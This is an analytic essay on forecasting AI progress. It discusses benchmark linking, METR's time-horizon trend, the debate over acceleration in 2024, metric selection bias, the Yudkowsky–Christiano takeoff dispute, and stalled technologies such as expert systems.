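Ho and colleagues fitted the linking model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairings. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The formula contains no dates, so it does not force capability to rise steadily over time.

Among models that set a record on release, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The result did not depend much on any particular group of benchmarks. When the researchers repeatedly dropped some at random, the median rate was 0.54.

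They also checked whether developers' choice of which results to publish inflated the estimates. They compared benchmarks from 2024 onwards on which at least one major developer had reported a score with those on which none had. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to between two and three months of progress, but chance could explain the difference. This is mildly reassuring about selective reporting, though the comparison covered only benchmarks that were already in Epoch AI's collection.

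The Epoch Capabilities Index is the version of this scale that Epoch AI keeps up to date. It puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 0.55 of the original units is roughly 13 points. Epoch AI published a snapshot based on 1,123 scores from 147 models on 39 benchmarks.

Its data snapshot includes only five models with scores on both GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder set of competition problems. All five scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on Mock AIME. The original GPT-4 scored highest of the five on GSM8K but tied for lowest on Mock AIME. These five pairs of scores provide almost no information about the relative discrimination of the two tests, so the link between them has to run through other benchmarks.

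The newest tests have a related weakness. Few models do well on them at first, so most scores fall on the flat lower end of the curve. Ho and colleagues suspected that this made their statistical model overestimate the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, which included FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. A model's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For example, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the software tasks that take a person an hour.

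The calculation closely resembles linking:

chance of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, which replaces difficulty, and h is the model's horizon, which replaces capability. Because people timed the tasks, METR does not have to infer difficulty from the scores of AI models. It also runs each model on the whole set of tasks, so it has no missing scores to estimate.

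In the results that Epoch AI compiled, the horizon was about 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The uncertainty is large for the longest horizons, and the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to more than twenty hours.

The time horizon still contains a join, because METR assembled its tasks from separate suites. The shortest tasks come from Software Atomic Actions, which tests single small steps. Most of the others come from HCAST, a suite of longer software tasks. Lewis estimates that the short suite supplies roughly the easiest quarter of all the tasks.

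Human timings also depend on who is timed. Lewis reports that, on tasks taken from METR's codebase, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired for timing. If the people timed on one suite were faster than those timed on the other, the two suites would not line up properly.

### The dispute over 2024

Epoch AI's April 2026 report relies heavily on joined series. It found that progress accelerated on three of four measures: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. On these three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models had. The finding held when the analysts interpolated between releases, so a burst of closely spaced launches can't explain it.

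Other estimates also show a speed-up but differ on its size and date. Ho and colleagues found that growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024, a factor of 1.95. Epoch AI's earlier analysis of the Index found a rise from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in the same month. It had only 17 record-setting models to work with, so its 90% intervals were wide, running from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. In METR's series, the same analysis found a smaller speed-up of 40% and dated it to October 2024.

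Even the latest date in that interval comes before o1-mini's release in September 2024, which makes it harder to credit reasoning models with the faster rate. But Epoch AI required its two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a faster rate, connected lines could only fit the jump by bending earlier.

This method also often produces false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which progress never accelerated, and their procedure still detected a doubling of the rate 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to look further.

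Lewis proposes that the tests changed at least as much as the systems. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. He calculates that their discrimination is about 1.5 times that of older benchmarks, or about twice without the penalty that Epoch AI uses to keep the estimated slopes small.

Higher discrimination would produce a false acceleration in a naive join, as in the table above, but the linking model estimates each test's discrimination and corrects for it. Lewis's argument therefore also requires the new tests to measure something different. In Lewis's summary, researchers began to give "reasoning tests to the reasoning models". Suppose capability consists of recall and reasoning, and a new model gains one unit of reasoning and no recall. Tests that draw equally on both would show a gain of half a unit, while tests of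 reasoning alone would show a full unit. As reasoning tests make up more of the collection, the same improvement in reasoning produces a larger gain in score.

Krakauer's tentative finding that scores on different tests became less closely related after reasoning models arrived fits this account, but Lewis admits that his evidence is "far from conclusive". Newer tests may in fact discriminate more between models, in which case the linking model handles them correctly. Older tests may also seem to discriminate less only because recent models all score near the maximum on them.

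Lewis makes a similar argument about METR's suites. A long task is a chain of small steps, so slight improvements at each step add up. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 50-step chain 36% of the time, while one at 99% completes it 60% of the time. Most of the gap between the one-point gain per step and the 24-point gain on the chain comes from using percentages. In log-odds, the gain on the chain is only about 1.4 times the gain on a single step. Still, if HCAST separates models more sharply than the short tasks do, steady progress would seem to speed up as models moved from the short tasks to HCAST. Lewis finds that total scores start to rise faster at about the point where the short tasks saturate.

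Claude Opus 4.6's results support his point about the difference between the suites. The model failed a few of the short tasks, but editing the data so that it passes all of them lowers its time horizon by about 25%. Those failures flattened the fitted curve. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses the 50% line at a shorter task length. A measure of ability should not fall when a model does better, so a single slope evidently doesn't suit both suites.

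Both sides can explain why WeirdML V2, a set of unusual coding tasks, showed no acceleration. For Lewis, it works as a control because it is a single benchmark with fairly low discrimination and no switch from old tests to new ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for its conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML has too little data from before reasoning models to tell which explanation is right.

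Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. When a commenter on the forum LessWrong cited this correlation as partial validation, Lewis agreed that it supports the idea that some models are more capable than others in a general sense. But the correlation doesn't show that either scale has evenly spaced units, and both scales could share the same kink if they moved from simpler to more demanding tasks at around the same time.

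The best evidence against Lewis comes from tests that did not change. Krakauer combined the scores of 19 models on the same five benchmarks into one general measure, which also rose faster from around the middle of 2024. Joining old scores to new ones cannot have caused that acceleration. But the sample is small, and a fixed set of tests can still favour reasoning models if enough of its questions reward reasoning, as the mathematics and science questions in this set probably do.

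The speed-up that discrimination alone can explain also has a rough limit. If new tests discriminate 1.5 times as sharply and the linking model corrected for none of it, steady growth would look like a 1.5-fold speed-up. Ho and colleagues found a 1.95-fold speed-up, so a real one of about 1.3-fold would remain. Lewis's higher figure of 2 would account for the whole speed-up, but only if the correction failed completely, which seems unlikely. The shift towards reasoning tests has no such limit, because its effect depends on how much more the new models gained in reasoning than in other skills. Some acceleration in mathematics and programming therefore looks probable, but a doubling in the pace of AI progress generally is much less certain.

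An analyst could test this more directly by refitting the Index with only the benchmarks released before 2024. Lewis decided against it because so few scores would remain that a real acceleration could disappear as easily as a false one. Running models from 2022 and 2023 on the newer tests would add overlap without discarding data, though many would score close to zero.

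## Metrics chosen after the fact

Running every model on one fixed set of tests would remove the need for linking, but an analyst would still have to choose which quantity to plot, whether to take its logarithm, which year to start from and which models to include. Hindsight metric choice means making those decisions after seeing which ones give a regular line. This can happen even if no benchmark disappears, and analysts can do it without noticing.

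The start date alone can greatly change the estimated trend. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has grown roughly exponentially, so its trend is usually described by its doubling time. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the historical doubling time at about 210 days. *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal blog, fitted trends to shorter, more recent periods after Claude Opus 4.6 came out. The last column of the table converts each doubling time into annual growth.

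| Period fitted | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2023 | 123 days | 8-fold |
| Since 2024, record-setting models only | 100 days | 13-fold |
| Last six months | 45.5 days | 260-fold |

Each of these is a straight line on a logarithmic chart and may describe its own period fairly well. But a forecaster who extends the last one will expect nearly eighty times as much growth over the next year as one who extends the first.

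The choice of models matters too. In November 2026, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew a METR chart of capability scores for Anthropic's models in *dprkay's Shortform*, using several selections, such as only public models or only the largest family at each date. METR had argued that a one-time jump when the Mythos models arrived could not explain the recent scores. dprkay found that a jump fit quite well if the slope afterwards was also 1.63 times as steep. The same scores could therefore be read as steady acceleration or as a jump followed by a milder speed-up.

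### How often luck produces a straight line

Suppose an analyst tries ten charts, and each has a 20% chance of looking straight by luck. If the charts are independent, the chance that none of them looks straight is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

A reader who sees only the best chart would think that something with a one-in-five chance had happened, when it was close to certain.

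Ten charts are easy to produce, since three quantities, each plotted on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale and from either of two start dates, make twelve. But charts of the same models tend to bend in the same places, so they aren't independent. If the twelve behave like three independent charts, the chance that at least one forms a straight line by luck falls to 49%.

Longer records also help, because twenty points seldom fall in a straight line by chance. If each chart had a 1% chance of looking straight by luck, at least one of ten independent charts would do so about 10% of the time. A straight line through many points is therefore still evidence of more than chance, even if the analyst searched for it, though a line through only six points may not be.

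### The Yudkowsky–Christiano dispute

Yudkowsky and Christiano, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, argued in a long written exchange in September 2021 about whether AI's effects would build up gradually, as Christiano expected. Yudkowsky thought that history only seemed to support this expectation, because people looking back at any development can find some step of it that was continuous.

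One of Yudkowsky's examples was the first nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago. An hour before it could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could. A historian looking for continuity could call that earlier state a precursor, but it would have given nobody useful warning. Yudkowsky also denied that a system with 95% of the necessary ideas must have anything like 95% of the effect, since the missing idea might be the one that makes the others useful.

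Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, illustrated Yudkowsky's view with an AI whose "effective IQ" starts at 0.1 and triples every year. It reaches about 8 after four years, 73 after six, and 219 after seven. In his example, the year it goes from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society. People later identify the right metric and see that the rate of progress never changed. The steady trend is real in this example, but it would not have helped anyone at the time, because they could measure effective IQ only vaguely and indirectly. They would also have needed to know what happens at 200.

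A commenter on Alexander's post went further, arguing that people can always find some quantity, group or period that a straight line roughly fits. That is a fair complaint about a line that somebody first drew after the event, but it is too strong if it means that every straight line is worthless, since the odds of a chance fit depend on how many charts people try and how many points each contains.

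Christiano's reply gives a reason to expect smoother progress in quantities that many people are working hard to improve. They take easy gains as soon as they find them, so few large ones remain. Yudkowsky had pointed out that a fairly small biological change separated chimpanzees from humans, with enormous consequences. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a simple change could greatly improve abilities that had been under little pressure. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that has made excellent products for years without a sales department. Sales leap when it opens one, but few companies that care about profit would have gone without one for so long.

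If Christiano is right, forecasters can choose a metric before they see the data by plotting what people are spending money to improve. But someone still has to decide what counts as the field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many had worked on flight if balloons and airships count. A defender of smooth progress who draws the boundary afterwards can explain away any jump by saying that too few people were working on that particular problem. Christiano answers that a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one and attracts serious investment before overtaking it, so the change is visible in advance. Sood and Tellis's data suggest that this pattern is not universal.

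Both men also cited examples that favoured their own views. Christiano cited ships, chess programs and world economic output, while Yudkowsky cited Bitcoin, the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers. More examples of either kind would do little to settle the disagreement, since history contains plenty of both.

A prediction made beforehand would be more useful, and Christiano offered one. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, though he gave about a one-in-three chance to a faster takeoff. This specifies both the quantity to measure and the result that would refute the prediction. But it doesn't distinguish his view from Yudkowsky's until very late, because Yudkowsky also expected output to stay on trend until shortly before AI ended the world. He thought regulation would keep earlier systems from having much economic effect.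 Another decade of smooth economic growth would therefore favour neither view.

To test the disagreement sooner, Christiano would have to name an ability that AI companies are competing to improve, forecast its path, and accept a large departure from that path as evidence against his view. Yudkowsky would have to name an ability that people already care about and predict a jump in a particular measure of it. If he predicts only that something will jump, he can choose the example afterwards as freely as the people he criticizes for finding smooth curves in hindsight.

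### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

The same problem arises when an analyst replaces a jagged curve with a smooth one. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance while models above a certain size did much better. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that much of this suddenness came from how the tasks were scored.

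Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a completely correct answer earns a mark, the model's score is p^5.

| Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

If a model's accuracy per digit rises by ten points at each step, its score for getting whole multi-digit answers right barely moves at first and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic, the sudden improvement became gradual. In a large collection of language tasks, they found that more than 92% of the reported sudden abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

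This is good evidence that a metric can create a break, but it doesn't show that partial credit is the correct measure or that the jump is an illusion. A business that needs correct invoices gets little from an invoice with four out of five digits right, so for that business usefulness really does jump. The smooth measure was also chosen after everyone had seen the jump. It helps forecasters only if they can predict both how it will rise and how it converts into complete answers. That is easy in the table only because the errors are independent and the rule is known.

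Later work found jumps that scoring does not explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and then improved, with both continuous and all-or-nothing scores. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the wrong answers on offer. Harsh scoring probably accounts for many of the reported jumps, but a smooth fall in loss still doesn't show when a model will become able to do a given task.

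### When past success picks the metric

People also choose metrics because they rose quickly in the past, and this can make progress appear to be slowing down. A measure that stands out for its past growth will tend to grow at a more ordinary rate later, even if technology as a whole is advancing as fast as ever. Moore's Law, for example, became famous because chips improved so fast for so long, and writers who think technology is stagnating often cite its slowdown, along with slower growth in crop yields.

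To see the size of this bias, suppose 100 measures of technology improve by an average of 2% a year. Each measure's rate in a given decade differs from that average for two reasons, one lasting and one temporary, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The fastest measure in the first decade would improve by about 5.5% a year on average. In the next decade, the same measure would average only about 3.8%, because only its lasting advantage would carry over. An analyst who followed only that measure would report a marked slowdown in technology, even though the average rate across all 100 measures had stayed the same.

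This is only a tendency. Vaccines had a famous record of success well before 2020, and the rapid development of Covid vaccines added to it. Broader measures, such as output per person, are less exposed to the bias because nobody chose them based on one field's good decades, but they are too broad for us to learn much about machine learning from them.

The two biases show up differently in later data. If an analyst picked a metric because it happened to look straight, later points should scatter or bend. If the analyst picked it for its fast growth, later growth should usually be slower. In both cases, the remedy is to judge the metric only on data that arrived after its publication, since earlier data may have influenced the choice.

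### METR's forecast and the results

METR's time horizon suits this test. METR proposed the metric in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. The leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. A working month is around 167 hours, or 200 times as long, so reaching it would take between seven and eight doublings, or about four and a half years at that rate.

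The chart then became famous. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposted it endlessly, and an engineer at Google DeepMind called it "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal. Readers can also choose a metric after the fact. Even if METR had only ever considered one metric, readers picked its chart over the many that other groups had published, probably in part because its line was tidy. Later data remove this problem as well.

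METR had also suggested that the more recent doubling time might be as short as four months, as *The Autonomous Frontier* notes. The table extends both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes and compares them with METR's later estimates.

| Model | Release | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.0 hours | 1.1 hours | 1.5 hours |
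| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 hours | 6.0 hours | about 12 hours |

The seven-month forecast was too low every time, and by February 2026 it was off by a factor of more than four. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a very wide 95% interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower end is twice the forecast. The four-month forecast was much closer and falls within that interval. It deserves a little less credit than if it had been METR's only forecast, because two forecasts are more likely than one to include a correct one.

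These results count against the idea that METR merely picked a metric that happened to show a steady trend. Growth sped up after publication, when metric selection bias would lead us to expect a slowdown. But the comparison covers only four models and less than a year. It also includes no change in what drives progress as clear as the switch to reasoning models, which came six months before METR published the trend. The later data therefore don't show that the trend would continue through another such change.

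METR also changed how it measures models. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 uses a larger set of tasks introduced in early 2026, and in March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results. Some important models have no estimate at all. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without a published horizon. Because the chart is so well known, AI companies may also start training their models for the kinds of task it covers. On Christiano's account, that would be a reason to expect steady gains on those tasks in particular.

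Forecasters who used the metric guessed too high in some cases and too low in others. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that very fast progress might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. The AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress, included an accelerating line for the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. A commenter in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) read that line as reaching four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's figure in August was 25 minutes.

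In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, after seeing the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was far too low. If the horizon doubled every four months, 12 hours in February would become almost 80 by the end of December. However, she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them.

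### Was it ever an exponential?

METR chose an exponential because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejected the S-shaped logistic curve because it saw no sign of growth slowing. It also noted that a logistic curve initially looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

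In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve, rather than METR's exponential, to the 15 record-setting models in METR's data, the latest from November 2025. They found that growth had passed its fastest point on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for the exponential.

Much of that difference comes from the choice of scale. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so a 10% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes counts about 750 times as much as a 10% error on GPT-4's 5 minutes. Their fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. They acknowledge that the two curves optimise different objectives and are not directly comparable.

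Later data are a better test than either measure of fit. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling when growth is fastest. Horizons were about 1.5 to 2.3 hours around June 2025, which implies a ceiling of roughly three to five hours. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon is far above that range, and even the lower end of its interval is slightly above it. The plateau this curve implies did not arrive, though Ge and colleagues had offered the curve to show how fragile such forecasts are, not as their own forecast.

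They also proposed a more interesting model, in which a system's horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants fitted to the data, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. Because the parts multiply, growth in reasoning can keep the total rising after the base model slows. In their fit, the base part grew fastest in November 2024, and the reasoning part would grow fastest in June 2026. After that, continued exponential growth would require another breakthrough. This is the same argument about overlapping S-curves, but here the assumption that a successor will arrive in time is explicit. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so Opus 4.6's result, which was higher than either predicted, gives little reason to prefer one over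 the other.

Goodness of fit does not separate an exponential from a logistic curve either. *AGI Progress Journal* fitted both to 13 record-setting models, including Opus 4.6, and found that the exponential explained 97.8% of the variation and the logistic curve 97.5%. But the logistic curve levels off at about 17 days, while the exponential never does.

A separate criticism is that doubling a time horizon is a bigger achievement at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder, while outside that range the proportional relationship holds fairly well. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is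 therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Before METR published its trend, horizons passed through this easy stretch as they rose from GPT-4's 5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50, so part of the earlier growth was easier to achieve. The models in the forecast comparison are all beyond it, which makes their gains more impressive and is another reason to trust the later data more than the earlier line.

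The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of people who succeeded at a task and treats the result as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed attempts, small samples and guessed times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR's more skilled testers tended to get the harder tasks, which would make the newest models' horizons too low. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

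### Beyond sixteen hours

METR's forecast became much harder to keep testing in May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its existing tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It described the results as consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, but relied partly on information from Anthropic. Without an upper limit, the results would also be consistent with an advance well above the trend.

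METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new chart includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. If a metric is judged only on data that came after it, the revised chart's record begins in November 2026.

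A different set of tasks would have produced a much lower line. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google for their internal research tasks. It puts the frontier horizon for September 2026 at 26.7 hours with 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest.

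The 26.7 hours is Naam's inference from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, not a METR measurement, and it describes the best model available, which may not be the one OpenAI or Google was using. When he compared estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. That gap is still large, probably in part because real research is messier than tasks a computer can mark. METR reports that models do worse on messier tasks, and that other fields show similar exponential trends at very different levels. A forecaster can therefore put more trust in the growth of METR's horizon on well-defined software tasks than in any claim about how many hours of ordinary work an AI system can do.

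## Stalled approaches that drop out of the comparison

Judging a metric only on later data guards against hindsight, but any metric covers only the systems that somebody built and tested. Once researchers give up on an approach, it adds no more points to the chart. This matters for forecasts based on past switches from one driver of AI progress to another. The usual history of AI has five drivers, from hand-coded rules to reinforcement learning for reasoning, and therefore four switches. All four succeeded, but the list includes only approaches that became drivers, so it could hardly show a failed switch.

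To calculate a success rate from four successes, a forecaster has to divide by the number of attempts. That number should include every approach that well-informed people expected to take over, whether or not it did. A list of successful switches omits the approaches that stalled, so the rate can't be calculated from the list alone.

### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. They wanted to study technologies that were improving, so they kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount and dropped the other 13, which included crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. In their data, the cost of nuclear electricity rose by an average of about 14% a year. For several decades,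 experts' forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

The test for keeping a technology compared its average yearly improvement with how much its cost jumped around:

t = average yearly fall ÷ (standard deviation of yearly changes ÷ √number of changes)

Geothermal electricity and Brazilian ethanol both improved by about 5% a year over about 25 years, or 0.05 in the logarithms Farmer and Lafond used. The standard deviation of the yearly changes was 0.02 for geothermal electricity, giving a t of about 12.5, and 0.22 for ethanol, giving a t of about 1.1. A series of that length needed a t of about 1.3 to pass, so the test kept geothermal electricity and dropped ethanol despite their equal average rates. The test therefore removed some uneven progress as well as some failures.

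Farmer and Lafond then checked how well they could have forecast the remaining 53. They went back to each past date, worked out the average change over the previous five years, and extended it up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

Here μ is the average yearly change. Forecasts get less accurate further ahead because shocks accumulate and a short record gives only a rough estimate of μ. If the forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes, the squared error τ years ahead should be proportional to τ + τ²/m. With m = 5, errors at twenty years should be about nine times as large as errors at one year. The real errors fitted the theory well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for correlation between successive shocks, although progress more than about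 eleven years ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

This is useful evidence about technologies that people already know to be improving. Some of the 53 had clear changes of trend, and the errors reflect those changes. But the results don't show how likely a promising new technology is to improve at all. A forecaster in the early years of nuclear power couldn't have excluded it on these grounds, because the test it failed used data from later decades.

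The selection may have distorted the error formula only slightly, because Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's own volatility. They also removed random halves of the 53 technologies and got much the same results. However, this check didn't include the 13 missing technologies, so it can't show what difference they would have made.

Even all 66 series would be an incomplete count of the technologies people tried. Farmer and Lafond chose them mainly because the data were available, and people seldom keep decades of cost records for a technology that nobody buys.

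Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, had used a similar database of 62 technologies without requiring them to have improved. That is a fairer sample, but each technology needed at least ten unbroken years of both price and production data, which excludes any that lasted less than a decade. Nagy and colleagues hoped that including many datasets would make any biases random, but adding more doesn't remove this one, because the ten-year rule applies to every dataset.

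The missing cases also limit what the study can show about why costs fall. Under Moore's law, as Nagy and colleagues use the term, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, it falls as total production accumulates. Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts, but the difference was small because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which makes the two laws' predictions nearly the same. Their predictions differ when production dwindles, because Moore's law still predicts falling costs. Annual production rarely fell much in this database, so it contains few cases that could distinguish the two laws. Someone who extends an AI trend by date similarly assumes that the effort behind it will continue.

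### Expert systems at their peak

The best-documented stalled approach in AI is the expert system, a program that applies rules obtained from human specialists. The rules are separate from the code that draws conclusions from them, so builders can change the rules without rewriting the rest of the program. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) describes early examples that diagnosed illnesses, worked out chemical structures and located deposits of valuable metals.

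The most famous commercial example was R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott built for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It took a customer's order for a VAX computer, worked out what had to change for the machine to function, and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together (McDermott, 1980, *R1*). By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC about $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

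People followed the progress of expert systems by counting rules, systems in use and money. The expert system XCON began with 480 rules, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's column *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that it had 6,200 after seven years. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a textbook account in which, by 1988, DEC had 40 expert systems in use and the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development.

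In early 1990, Cutter Information Corp.'s trade newsletter *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) included a table comparing its sales forecasts for 1989 with its estimates of actual sales. The table covers three kinds of software used to build expert systems.

| Type of tool | Sold in 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Sold in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized, for PCs and workstations | 3,500 | 7,000 | 4,500 |
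| Mainframe | 175 | 400 | 237 |
| Based on the programming language Lisp | 900 | 1,100 | 970 |

Sales rose in every row, so a chart of any row would have sloped upwards, but all three forecasts were too high. The forecast of 7,000 was too high partly because the newsletter had mistakenly started from a 1988 figure that included some European sales. Its editors admitted that their method was less than scientific and that they didn't believe any specific number was correct. They still announced that "the AI winter is over" and expected 1991 and 1992 to be even better than 1990.

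*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) mentions a predicted market of $4 billion that turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller. A former industry analyst recalls in *AI memories*, on Software Memories, that the business never grew very large but got too much attention, including from him.

Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about profitable programs for narrow jobs, and that few experts were predicting human-level AI in the near future. A count of promising approaches should therefore include expert systems as a technology that many people expected to transform business. They fell short of that expectation, even though it was more modest than general intelligence.

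### How expert systems stalled and left the record

Keeping the rules up to date was a large part of the problem. Firms that had bought software to automate expertise found that they had to hire new experts to maintain it. Soloway reports that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. According to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems by 1989, and few other companies could afford anything similar.

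Senator adds that the programs were brittle, meaning they became unreliable at the edges of what their rules covered. They couldn't learn, and they handled uncertain information badly. Even a program that worked might save little effort, because the task it performed could be a small part of the job, as diagnosis is for a doctor.

Gill's findings complicate this technical explanation. He took systems from a catalogue of commercial applications compiled in 1987 and telephoned to find out what had become of them. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were thriving. The failures usually seemed to happen because users had not accepted the system, its developers had left, or the company's priorities had changed, rather than because of poor technical performance or missed economic targets.

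Like the mutual-fund study by Elton and colleagues, Gill's survey is much better evidence than a collection of famous successes or failures. But Gill could study only the systems he could trace, and those that had vanished completely were probably harder to trace. His survey is also more useful for explaining why existing systems closed than why the method didn't spread to harder jobs, where Senator's technical limits may have mattered more.

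Interest in AI fell sharply. According to Haigh's later *Communications of the ACM* column, "Between the Booms", combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, bottomed out around 1999 and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s.

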